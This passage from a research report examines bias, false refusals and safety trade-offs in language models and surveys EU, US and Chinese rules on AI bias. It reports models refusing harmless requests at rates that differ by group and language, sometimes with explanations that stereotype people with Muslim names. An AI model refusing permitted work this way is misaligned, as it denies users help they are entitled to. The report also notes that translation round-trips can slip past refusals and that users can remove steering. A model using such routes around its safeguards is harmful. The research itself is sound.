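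The refusals may also have lowered the measured rate of stereotypes. On race and ethnicity, 39.2% of GPT-5.2's English completions were stereotyped, compared with 51.2% in Swahili. The paper's statistics imply 600 such prompts in each language, so about 235 English completions were stereotyped. If the judge counted refusals as free of stereotypes, those 235 all came from the 496 prompts the model answered, a rate of 47%. Refusals would then account for most of the 12-point gap, and the model would be only slightly more prone to stereotypes in Swahili when it did answer.

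The Swahili prompts came from Google Translate, and native speakers found frequent mistakes in grammar and vocabulary, including a wrong word for "Sikh". GPT-5.2 might have refused more often if the Swahili had been better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its refusals depend on particular English words, which fits the results, but they couldn't look inside the model to check.

### Names that made Llama 2 refuse

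Unequal refusals between groups are an older problem. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 2, which according to Meta produced no toxic text on a standard test about minority groups. The researchers turned the stereotypes in that test into harmless sentences with a name and a blank, such as "[NAME] got into the plane to [BLANK]", and used each sentence with names associated with different groups. They read and labelled all 21,504 answers from three sizes of Llama 2 and from the earlier Llama 1.

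| Model | Full answer | Refusal | Harmful refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 91% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 74% | 19% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 75% | 17% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 55% | 35% | 9% | 0% |

A refusal is harmful when its explanation, however polite, makes a harmful association that was not in the prompt. When a prompt said that Mohammed had signed up his children for an activity, the largest Llama 2 model declined to suggest anything that might promote violence, but it suggested an art class when the parent was named John. A toxicity classifier gave every answer in the study a score of zero because the refusals were polite.

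The smallest Llama 2 model refused 22% of prompts with Muslim names and 2% of those with white American names. For the largest model, the rates were 40% and 26%. It also gave harmful refusals, which were counted separately, to 10% of prompts with Muslim names and 6% of those with white American names.

Safety training seems to have replaced openly offensive answers with refusals that affect some groups more than others. The comparison with Llama 1 isn't entirely fair, since that model was not a chatbot and received the prompts in a different form. This problem doesn't affect comparisons between names within Llama 2. But each group had only a few names, and common names such as Mohammed and Fatima led to more refusals than rarer ones such as Jafar, so the exact rates depend on the choice of names.

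### Refusals by group in 21 open models

Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open models in English, measuring how often each refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). On OR-Bench, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B had rates of 0.8% and 0.2%. A developer may therefore be able to reduce false refusals without increasing unsafe answers.

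Refusals also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall, but 11.5% of those about Latino people and 16.3% of those about Jewish people. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a message whose writer was proud to be Jewish and called Judaism "my heritage and my identity".

A comparison of total refusal rates can mislead if one group appears in more of the toxic prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore calculate an adjusted rate for each group, which gives every group the same mix of harmless and toxic prompts:

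adjusted rate = P(refusal | group, harmless) × P(harmless) + P(refusal | group, toxic) × P(toxic)

Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmless prompts and 60% of toxic ones, regardless of which group they concern. If 40% of the prompts about group A and 60% of those about group B are toxic, the model refuses 30% of all prompts about A and 40% of those about B. Adjusting both groups to an equal mix of harmless and toxic prompts gives each a refusal rate of 35%. In the audit, this correction was small, at most about one percentage point for Llama-3-8B.

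The 16.3% figure needs no such correction because it covers only prompts labeled harmless, but it depends on ToxiGen's labels being right. If more of the supposedly harmless statements about Jewish people were subtly hostile, a careful model would refuse more of them.

The audit also reports that models protect disabled people less well against hateful output, but this finding depends largely on the results for one model, Airavata. In most of the other models, unsafe answers about people with mental disabilities were no more common than those about several other groups.

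### Requests to clean up hateful text

To reduce harm, a forum moderator might ask a model to rewrite an abusive post so that it makes the same point without the abuse. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave nine models this task with three English collections of toxic posts. The models refused 2.7% to 32.5% of the time, depending on the model and the collection. These figures include answers that rewrote the post but added a lecture about it.

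For each kind of target, the researchers calculated

bias ratio = target's share of refused posts / target's share of all posts

The researchers found that posts attacking a nationality were, on average, 1.63 times as common among refused posts as among all posts. The ratio was 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political views, but 0.99 for disability and 0.81 for gender. A moderator would therefore get less help with abuse of immigrants or Muslims than with abuse of women.

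The targeted group may not explain the differences in refusals. The models also tended to refuse posts more often when they were more toxic, and Im and colleagues didn't adjust the ratios for that. If the posts about nationality were more toxic than the posts about gender, the ratios would differ even if the target had no effect. Some refusals are also not clearly false, because the models were instructed to keep the original meaning. Some posts say little except that a nationality is inferior, and a polite version that kept this meaning would still be hate speech.

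Refusal rates also varied by language. Gemma2 9B refused more than 40% of Spanish posts, while GPT-4o mini refused 0.44% of Chinese ones. The posts came from different collections, so these rates don't isolate the effect of language.

Im and colleagues think refusal rates are low in Chinese probably because the models are bad at recognising hateful Chinese. When they translated English posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini rewrite them and translated the results back, refusals fell from 11.8% to 1.1%. This helps moderators, but if the researchers are right about the cause, it works because of a weakness in the model's safeguards. They warn that the method could also make unsafe content harder to detect.

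### Do newer models refuse less?

Meta's newer models refuse simple harmless prompts much less often than Llama 2 did. Al Hasan and Biswas tested the models on BOLD, a set of sentence openings from Wikipedia articles about people, occupations and beliefs. Llama-2-7B refused 8.9%, Llama-3-8B 2.8%, Llama-3.1-8B 0.5% and Llama-3.3-70B 0.01%, though Llama-3.3-70B is also far larger than the others. On ToxiGen's harmless prompts about minorities, the refusal rate rose from 6.6% for Llama-2-7B to 17.1% for Llama-3-8B, then fell to 8.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.0% for Llama-3.3-70B.

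Some commercial models also now rarely refuse harmless requests. Anthropic tested its 2026 models on harmless requests about sensitive subjects in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of them and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 0.59%. With the Claude.ai system prompt, the rates rose to 0.34% and 1.54%. These rates combine the seven languages, so they could hide differences between them, except where the rate is zero. The test included no low-resource languages.

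*HealMed* (2026) tested models on medical questions in nine languages, including Swahili and Zulu. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, refused none of the questions in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused about two of 3,600 questions across all nine languages, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. But low refusal rates on medical questions may not hold for other kinds of requests. GPT-5.2, for example, has refused to complete sentences about race.

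Recent open models vary much more in how often they refuse harmless prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues took harmful prompts, replaced the dangerous parts with harmless ones and translated the results into dozens of languages. GPT-OSS-20B refused 32% of one set of these prompts and 45% of the other, while Gemma-4-31B refused 3% and 8%. Human experts agreed that a prompt was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked, so the true rates of false refusal are probably lower.

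They also trained four smaller models on safety data in 44 languages. This data included harmless prompts with helpful answers. The table shows the models' results on prompts in 60 languages before and after this training.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 23.2% → 6.0% | 2.3% → 1.3% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 6.3% | 10.3% → 1.4% |
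| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% → 5.3% | 15.9% → 2.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 2.7% → 19.8% | 21.5% → 2.9% |

Every model became safer. Both Apertus models also refused fewer harmless prompts, but Olmo refused seven times as many. Adding languages to the safety data can therefore improve protection, but whether it increases or reduces usefulness depends on the model. All four models also got worse at school mathematics.

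Fewer refusals don't guarantee equally good answers. The Decoder describes an analysis by Anthropic in which recent Claude models were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and more likely to question assumptions and correct details in English and Russian. A Hindi speaker who gets fewer corrections may get a worse answer, although the analysis doesn't connect this to safety training. Outside researchers can't easily test for a connection, because the comparison that Yoon and colleagues made would require a version of Claude without safety training, and companies don't release such versions of their commercial models.

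## Reducing skew and harmful output together

Safety measures can suppress a group's dialect, remove its text from the training data or make a model less useful to its members. Correcting skew might also increase harmful output, or reduce one bias but worsen another. Experiments have found side effects from both debiasing and safety training, but these depend heavily on the model and the method. Some debiased models also gave fewer harmful answers.

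### More mentions, more insults

Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories, of which 20 mention a minority group and one of those 20 contains an insult to the group. The developer adds text about the group to the training data, and the retrained model mentions it in 120 of 1,000 stories. If 5% of those stories still contain an insult, output skew has fallen but the number of insulting stories has risen from one to six, even though a story about the group is no more likely to insult it than before. To keep the total at one, the developer would have to cut the rate from 5% to about 0.8%.

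A measured increase in toxicity can also be false, because toxicity classifiers often flag harmless text in African American English (AAE) as toxic. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts in standard English and 10% of harmless texts in AAE. If a model writes only harmless text and the share of its texts in AAE rises from 1% to 10%, the share of flagged texts rises from 2.1% to 2.8%. A developer who trusted the classifier would think the model had become a third more toxic, and might take the dialect out again.

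These calculations show how a conflict could arise but not how often one does. To find out, researchers would have to correct a model's output skew against a stated target and count harmful texts before and after. The experiments below are narrower and mostly test whether a model prefers stereotypes in prepared sentences or questions.

### Removing one bias can shift another

Researchers can often find a direction in a model's internal activity for a concept such as gender, much as Oppong and colleagues did for refusals. One debiasing method subtracts the part of the activity that lies along that direction:

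h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here h is the activity and v is the gender direction, with length 1. If w is the direction for religion, also with length 1, then the part of the activity that concerns religion becomes

h′ · w = h · w − (h · v)(v · w)

Removing the gender direction also changes the religion value unless the two directions are at right angles (v · w = 0). For example, with h · v = 2, h · w = 0.2 and v · w = 0.5, the religion value goes from 0.2 to −0.8, so a slight lean becomes a strong one in the opposite direction.

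Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tried this method and three others on ten models with one to seven billion parameters. They targeted gender, race, religion or profession, one at a time, and then measured all four. Their test, StereoSet, gives a context such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and compares the probabilities of a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated next sentence. The score is

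score = L × min(S, 100 − S)/50

L is the percentage of cases in which the model gives at least one of the relevant sentences a higher probability than the unrelated one, and S is the percentage in which it gives the stereotype the higher probability. An ideal model has an L of 100 and an S of 50, which gives a score of 100.

The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the 160 experiments. Scores for the other biases got significantly worse in 31.5% of the 480 checks.

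Some of that damage may reflect weaker language modeling rather than more bias. If L falls from 90 to 80 while S stays at 60, the score falls from 72 to 64, even though the model is no more stereotyped. The religion test also has only 78 examples, so a few changed answers can look like a large side effect. Chand and colleagues attribute the damage to overlapping representations, which is plausible, but they didn't measure the overlap.

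Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, found a clearer case. They trained three models on questions about gender from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, and then tested them on other attributes. A typical question describes a male and a female preschool teacher and asks which one is bad at the job. The text gives the answer in only half the questions, and in the rest the right choice is "unknown" or an equivalent. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

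| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity, answer unknown | 88.7 → 95.3 | 68.5 → 80.1 | 94.8 → 96.3 |
| Physical appearance, answer unknown | 88.8 → 77.8 | 57.6 → 43.3 | 88.1 → 85.7 |
| Physical appearance, answer given | 47.3 → 72.5 | 68.0 → 88.2 | 66.9 → 75.6 |

Training on gender had the good side effect of improving the models' answers about race and ethnicity. But all three models got worse at saying that they couldn't judge someone by physical appearance. They also got much better at the appearance questions that the text did answer, so the training probably made them more likely to name a person whether or not the text justified it. Some of the gains may reflect practice with the question format, because the training and test questions came from the same benchmark.

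Both studies test conflicts between kinds of bias. Neither measured hateful or illegal output.

### Debiasing and safety training in sequence

In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how debiasing and safety training affect each other. They combined two debiasing methods with two kinds of safety training, in both orders, on six models with one to eight billion parameters.

One debiasing method, Unbias, trains a model to forget stereotypical associations and keep anti-stereotypical ones. The other, task-vector editing, trains a copy of the model to be more biased, then subtracts a scaled version of the resulting parameter change from the original model. The safety methods were DPO, which trains on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, and CAT, which trains a model to stay safe even when small changes to the numerical form of a prompt push it towards a harmful answer.

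The safety test used 404 requests for harmful content, including toxic text and help with malicious acts. The bias test used StereoSet again, but this time scored only how far S was from 50, on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1.

Debiasing alone usually didn't make a model less safe. By the paper's figures, the rate of harmful answers fell in eight of 12 cases and rose in four. The worst case was Gemma 2 2B, where Unbias raised the rate from 57% to 73%.

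Combining the methods caused more trouble. Debiasing a model after safety training weakened its safety in nine of 24 runs. Safety training after debiasing brought back some of the stereotyping in 17 of 24 runs, including all 12 that used CAT. The results for Qwen2.5 7B show how much the order can matter:

| Training | Harmful answers | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 0.29 |
| CAT only | 0.6% | 0.32 |
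| Unbias only | 69.4% | 0.03 |
| Unbias, then CAT | 0.7% | 0.17 |
| CAT, then Unbias | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Task-vector editing only | 47.6% | 0.10 |
| Task-vector editing, then CAT | 0.0% | 0.14 |
| CAT, then task-vector editing | 28.7% | 0.05 |

CAT barely changed the stereotype score of the original model, so it doesn't seem to create much bias of its own. But it reversed about half of what Unbias had achieved:

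share of gain lost = (0.170 − 0.032)/(0.294 − 0.032) ≈ 53%

Using CAT first and Unbias second gave low scores for both skew and harmful output. The same order worked badly with task-vector editing, which brought harmful answers back up to 28.7%. Developers therefore can't rely on a general rule about which step should come first.

Meng and colleagues ran each combination only once, so another run might give different results. They checked that most models kept their general knowledge, but they didn't test for false refusals. A model that answers almost no harmful requests may also refuse many harmless ones. They had also already trained every model on facts about invented authors for a separate privacy test, and that training may have weakened the original safeguards.

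To explain the conflicts, the researchers examined the models' internal activity in 11 cases. In all eight cases where the later training weakened the earlier protection, it shifted that activity in the opposite direction from the earlier training. In the other three, it shifted the activity in the same direction. This fits the idea that bias and safety training alter shared representations, but only three of the 11 cases paired debiasing with safety training, and the rest involved privacy.

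The researchers then added a penalty for reversing the changes made by the earlier training. They tested it on Qwen2.5 7B with one bias method, Unbias, followed by one safety method, CAT. The stereotyping no longer returned, and CAT reduced harmful answers as much as before. The result is promising, but it comes from a single case. To use the penalty, a developer needs access to the model before and after the earlier training and must find the relevant directions for each protection.

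### Evidence from fine-tuning and compression

Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, looked for a relationship between safety and bias in 235 fine-tuned versions of four models. The fine-tuning used ordinary conversations and wasn't meant to make the models safer or less biased. Overall, safer versions tended to be less biased on BBQ questions where the text gave the answer. Where it didn't, bias had no significant relationship with safety. Safer and more useful versions of Gemma tended to be more biased, while safer and more useful versions of Mistral tended to be less biased.

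It would be easy to read the Gemma result as proof that safety causes bias, but there is a duller explanation. The bias score for questions with a given answer is

bias = 2 × (stereotypical answers / answers that name a person) − 1

A model that picks people at random scores about 0, which counts as unbiased. Fine-tuning made Gemma less safe and less accurate on average, so the most damaged versions could have looked both less safe and less biased. Taraghi and colleagues removed versions that had become very bad at conversation, but milder damage could have the same effect.

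Developers can make a model cheaper to run by pruning it, which means setting some of its parameters to zero, but this can make it more biased. *Debias-SparseGPT* (Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues, 2026) modifies a standard pruning method called SparseGPT. The modified version is designed to preserve the difference in how a model represents paired sentences, such as "Women don't know how to drive" and the same sentence about men. It is meant to prevent pruning from adding bias, not to remove bias the model already had.

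The study tested bias with questions whose correct answer was "not stated" and safety with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The table compares ordinary pruning with the study's version when each removed a quarter of the parameters.

| Model | Correct "not stated" answers | Unsafe answers on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.6% → 60.5% | 26.5% → 19.0% |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 17.8% → 21.5% | 51.0% → 42.5% |
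| Qwen-2.5-7B | 70.6% → 74.4% | 5.5% → 2.5% |

Unsafe answers also fell slightly on RealToxicityPrompts, though for Llama the difference was only about six texts in 1,200. Debiasing therefore didn't make the models less safe here, and may have made them safer. But Proskurina and colleagues didn't report safety results for the unpruned models, so pruning itself could still have made them less safe. All the tests were in English. Results under heavier pruning were mixed. When the researchers removed half of Qwen's parameters without a fixed pattern, the model pruned with their new method correctly answered "not stated" about 80% of the time, compared with 78% after ordinary pruning. When they removed half in a fixed pattern, the figure was only 24.9%, compared with 28.5% after ordinary pruning and 73.2% before any pruning. Both methods use sample text to decide which parameters to remove. With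 ordinary conversations added to that text, the new method scored 47.3% and ordinary pruning 42.5%.

### Keeping toxic text and steering the model afterwards

If developers could control toxicity after training, they might not need to filter the training data so strictly, and could keep more of the harmless dialect and minority text that filters delete. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* gives a reason to think that toxic training text can make this control easier. A concept that is rare in the training data tends to share its internal direction with unrelated concepts, so pushing a model away from it also disturbs them. With more examples, the concept gets a more separate direction, and v · w in the formula for subtracting a direction gets closer to 0.

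The researchers trained one-billion-parameter models on text from C4, the filtered web collection. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and added between 0% and 25% from 4chan, an anonymous forum whose posts they treated as almost entirely toxic. They found the 30 components of each model that best distinguished toxic from harmless text, and shifted those components' activity away from toxicity while the model wrote. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means the model predicts ordinary text less well.

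| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. With weak steering, it was much less toxic than the weakly steered C4 model, and its perplexity was only about 5% higher than that of the unsteered C4 model. Strong steering almost eliminated measured toxicity on ToxiGen, but raised perplexity by nearly 90%. The 4chan text also made DPO more effective, lowering toxicity on ToxiGen after DPO from 38.9 to 27.5. Steering worked best with about 10% 4chan text, and larger amounts reduced the benefit.

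The experiment doesn't show that this approach would protect minorities or their dialects. The extra text was abuse from 4chan, not harmless text that a filter had wrongly removed, and the researchers didn't report results by group or dialect. They also scored the outputs with Perspective, and a model that had stopped mentioning minorities could still score well, much as the detoxified versions of GPT-2 became less toxic while getting worse at handling AAE. The approach also creates a security risk, because anyone who can download the model can switch off the steering, leaving a model more toxic than one trained on C4 alone.

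### Better labels and safety data in more languages

Speakers of a dialect can relabel a toxicity classifier's training data to correct labels that wrongly mark harmless dialect as toxic. Retraining the classifier on the corrected data would improve the data filters, detoxification methods and safety tests that use it.

The measured gain comes from relabelling tweets with GPT-3, which costs less than using dialect speakers. When Zhou and colleagues did this, false flags on harmless AAE tweets fell by about a quarter. A similar cut for the invented classifier above, from 10% to about 7.6%, would remove some 30% of the false rise in toxicity. Dialect speakers might do better than GPT-3, but they don't always agree. In the study by Deas and colleagues, AAE speakers agreed no better than chance on which texts would reinforce stereotypes. A developer would also have to check that the new classifier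 still catches abuse written in the dialect, since a classifier can reduce false flags by flagging less of everything.

Refusals that a model learns in English may not carry over to other languages, so a developer can also train it with harmful requests to decline and harmless ones to answer in the user's own language. The multilingual training by Neuwinger and colleagues made all four of their models safer, and two of them also refused fewer harmless prompts, so better protection doesn't have to mean more false refusals. However, one model made many more false refusals, and all four became worse at mathematics.

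Native speakers could improve this data by writing examples with local insults and targets, which translated American examples would probably miss. They would also need to write harmless examples, because if a local minority's name appears only in requests the model should refuse, the model could learn to refuse anything that mentions the group.

### Reporting results for each group

Reporting results separately for each group makes a harmful side effect harder to overlook. In the tests by Paraschou and colleagues, physical appearance accounts for about 5% of the questions across the nine attributes. Llama's 14-point drop in accuracy on the appearance questions with no given answer would by itself lower its overall accuracy on such questions by only about 0.7 points, and gains on other attributes more than offset that.

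For each group and language, a developer could report both how often the model gives harmful answers to harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, since neither rate means much alone. To cover skew as well, the developer could report each group's share of characters against a stated target, and insults as a share of the texts that mention the group.

The main drawback is the amount of testing. With 16 groups, ten languages, and 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts for each combination, a developer needs 160,000 answers, and native speakers have to check many of the prompts. Even then, a measured false refusal rate of 5% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. If the model treated all 160 combinations alike, about eight would still look significantly different at the usual 5% threshold. Developers should therefore repeat a surprising result with new prompts before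 retraining the model to fix it, because retraining could make results worse for another group.

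## What laws and standards mean by bias mitigation

Laws and official guidance on AI often ask developers to mitigate bias without defining it. In the European Union, a chatbot's racist answer can already be illegal, but it is usually legal for a chatbot to write many inoffensive stories that include no minority characters. In the United States, a 2025 order on government purchasing treats some attempts to correct this kind of omission as a form of bias.

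### One output or many

In their chapter *Generative Discrimination*, Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2024) divide discriminatory output into two categories. Demeaning and abusive content, such as an insult, can do harm in a single text or image. Inadequate representation appears only in a larger set of outputs, for example when a model mostly mentions men in well-paid jobs. They wrote the chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of the Foundations and Regulation of Generative AI* (Hacker, Engel and colleagues, 2026).

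The two categories roughly match harmful output and output skew, except that Hacker and colleagues put stereotyping with abusive content. Some stereotypes are visible only across many outputs. In a 2023 test they describe, the Washington Post prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to show a person receiving social services. The images showed only non-white people, although 63% of Americans who received food stamps were white. No single image was wrong, and adding more minority characters would not have corrected the skew.

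Hacker and colleagues leave open which distribution a model's output should match. They would prefer pictures of heart surgeons to reflect a fairer society rather than today's workforce, but they accept that the answer may differ between countries.

### Discrimination and hate speech in European law

EU directives ban discrimination and harassment based on gender, age, ethnicity, religion or belief, disability and sexual orientation, in fields such as employment, even when the organisation doesn't intend them. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of one of these characteristics. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts a group at a particular disadvantage, without a good enough reason. An employer who demands flawless German for a job that doesn't need it may be discriminating indirectly by ethnicity. Harassment violates people's dignity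 and creates a hostile environment.

Hacker and colleagues assess how the rules apply to generated content:

| Output | Direct discrimination | Harassment |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Yes | Yes |
| Other negative speech | Generally no | Possible |
| Harmful stereotypes | Generally no | Generally no |
| Inadequate representation | Generally no | Generally no |
| Misclassification | Disputed | Possible |

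Skew is hard to challenge because a claimant has to show a particular disadvantage, such as being refused a loan. Someone who sees only male chief executives in a chatbot's stories hasn't lost anything that a court can easily identify. A claim is easier to make when generated text affects a decision. In Zollo and colleagues' simulated hiring system, a model's summaries led to fewer interviews for Black and Hispanic applicants. An employer that used such a system could face a discrimination claim, even if no summary contained an offensive word.

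The directives don't prescribe a test or an acceptable error rate. A court looks at what happened to the people affected. The company that used the model is usually liable, even if another company built it. Hacker and colleagues want developers to share the liability, since they choose the training data.

A separate EU decision from 2008 requires member states to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Some countries protect other groups too. The decision covers intentional conduct, so it applies more clearly to a person who publishes a chatbot's propaganda than to the chatbot. It is also unclear whether an answer in a private chat counts as public, whereas Grok posted its antisemitic remarks on a social network.

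Other laws require companies to act on particular outputs. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to remove illegal content they host after learning of it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that a search company could be liable for autocomplete suggestions that violated a person's rights if it took no reasonable steps to prevent them. Hacker and colleagues expect courts to apply similar reasoning to language models. A company could comply by blocking the output in question, which would not reduce skew.

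### Two readings of Article 10

Article 10 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the current text.

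Article 10 doesn't define bias. Hacker and colleagues point out that regulators could read the term technically, as a lack of diversity in the data, or more broadly, to include demeaning and abusive content. A developer might respond to the first reading by adding text written by groups missing from the data, and to the second by deleting abusive text.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires data that is "sufficiently representative" and has suitable statistical properties for the groups the system will affect. It also requires developers to consider where and in what setting people will use the system, which could cover local languages. These requirements support reading bias as skew across language and ethnic groups. The reference to fundamental rights could also support reading it as harmful content, because dignity is one of those rights.

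A developer who follows one reading of "bias mitigation" can make the data worse under the other. C4's blocklist, for example, removed some abusive text but also made African American English (AAE) scarcer in the data.

The conflict is avoidable, because Article 10's data requirements depend on the system's intended purpose. A model that summarises job applications has no obvious need for hateful forum posts. A filter that removed abuse and kept harmless text in dialect would satisfy both readings.

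Developers will have to show compliance through technical documentation and an assessment of the system. Hacker and colleagues warn that nobody can reliably predict a model's output from its training data alone, so balanced data wouldn't prove that the answers are fair.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or asylum. It doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot that invents a fictional doctor, but the same model could be covered as part of a hiring tool. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, FRA (2025), warns that loopholes could appear unless regulators clarify which systems count as high-risk.

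Organisations that use high-risk systems must also ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. Hacker and colleagues count prompts as input data and argue that a prompt mentioning only men could breach this rule if the output is meant to concern everyone.

### What the 2026 changes did

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 10 and made other changes to the AI Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms. These are the main dates for bias and harmful output:

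| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Wider permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias | 27 July 2026 |
| Ban on certain systems that generate sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 10, for high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 10, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

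In December 2026, developers therefore don't yet have to comply with Article 10. Most high-risk systems already on the market when it starts to apply will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The new Article 4a lets developers of any AI system or model use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to find and correct bias. Previously, only developers of high-risk systems could do this. Developers may use the data only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The EU's data protection bodies had asked for the strict necessity requirement in a January 2026 opinion, according to the National Law Review.

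This permission will probably help more with service gaps than with output skew. An auditor can measure output skew by counting the invented doctors in a chatbot's output, without collecting anyone's personal data. To find out whether a chatbot serves an ethnic minority worse, the auditor may need messages from real users who have stated their ethnicity. Invented names are often enough for swap tests, so a developer would struggle to justify using real people's data for them.

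Article 4a expressly creates no duty to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk. A company may use sensitive data to check its chatbot's answers for bias, but it may also choose not to check.

The new ban on sexual content is much more demanding. It covers systems built to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers other systems if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with them and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Union lists data cleaning, refusal training and content filters among the possible safeguards, all of which are standard tools against harmful output. But the ban doesn't cover hateful text or require a balanced cast of characters.

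### General-purpose models

The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which include the large models behind chatbots. Developers must have a copyright policy and document how they built a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers use the code's documentation form to give details of bias mitigation in the training data. The form doesn't require any particular level of fairness, and most free, open-source models are exempt.

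Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to highly capable models. The Act's introductory text gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) criticised a draft of the accompanying code for making developers' assessment of these risks optional.

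The final *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires every company that signs it to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Bias and hateful content are separate items among the examples that companies must draw on when they look for further risks. The code therefore distinguishes between the two but doesn't automatically require companies to address either.

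Under the code, the company first judges whether skewed or hateful text is a systemic risk, although the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026. The company could argue that such text isn't a systemic risk because small models produce it too, and a critic could reply that a more capable model reaches more people and influences more decisions. Signing the code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

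If a company did classify bias as a systemic risk, it would have to meet a high standard of evidence. The code suggests large enough samples, tests of statistical significance and reports on how well human labellers agree. Many published bias tests would probably not meet that standard.

### American standards and the order on "woke AI"

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, AI 600-1, in July 2024. One of the 12 risks it lists is "harmful bias or homogenization", which includes skewed output and worse performance for some groups, languages or dialects. Another covers dangerous, violent or hateful content and also includes stereotyping. An organisation that assigned each risk to a different team could therefore have two teams working on the same output.

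In its generative AI profile, NIST suggests different tests for different outputs. For systems that produce categories or numbers, such as a hiring tool's scores, it recommends measures like demographic parity and equalized odds. For open-ended text, it suggests changing the group named in a prompt, or using vague prompts such as "leader" to see what kind of person the model describes. NIST doesn't set pass marks or a target distribution. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the broader NIST framework that the profile supplements.

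The same month, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be politically neutral, and must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into the answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

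The order gives DEI as an example of such an ideology, and its description of DEI includes manipulating how a model represents race or sex. One of its examples is an image model that changed the race of the Pope and the Vikings, much as Gemini did. Under this approach, what a developer did on purpose matters more than what the model produces. A model that portrays 90% of engineers as men because of its training data may comply, while one tuned to portray half of them as women may not.

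The truthfulness rule is easier to reconcile with bias mitigation. A historical picture of Viking warriors should be accurate, and so should an answer about who works in an occupation. But the order sets no target for a fictional doctor, whose ethnicity can't be true or false.

In December 2025, the White House budget office followed with guidance requiring agencies to ask vendors for a way to report answers that break the principles and for documents such as a model card, which describes a model and its tests. Agencies can also ask about system prompts and bias tests. Vendors therefore show compliance mainly through disclosure, and the guidance sets no numerical limit on skew.

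### China's tests

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023 and apply to services for the public in mainland China. Article 4 bans content that promotes ethnic hatred, along with other illegal content such as calls to overthrow the state. It also requires developers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, region, gender and other characteristics when they choose training data and when they design, train and run a model.

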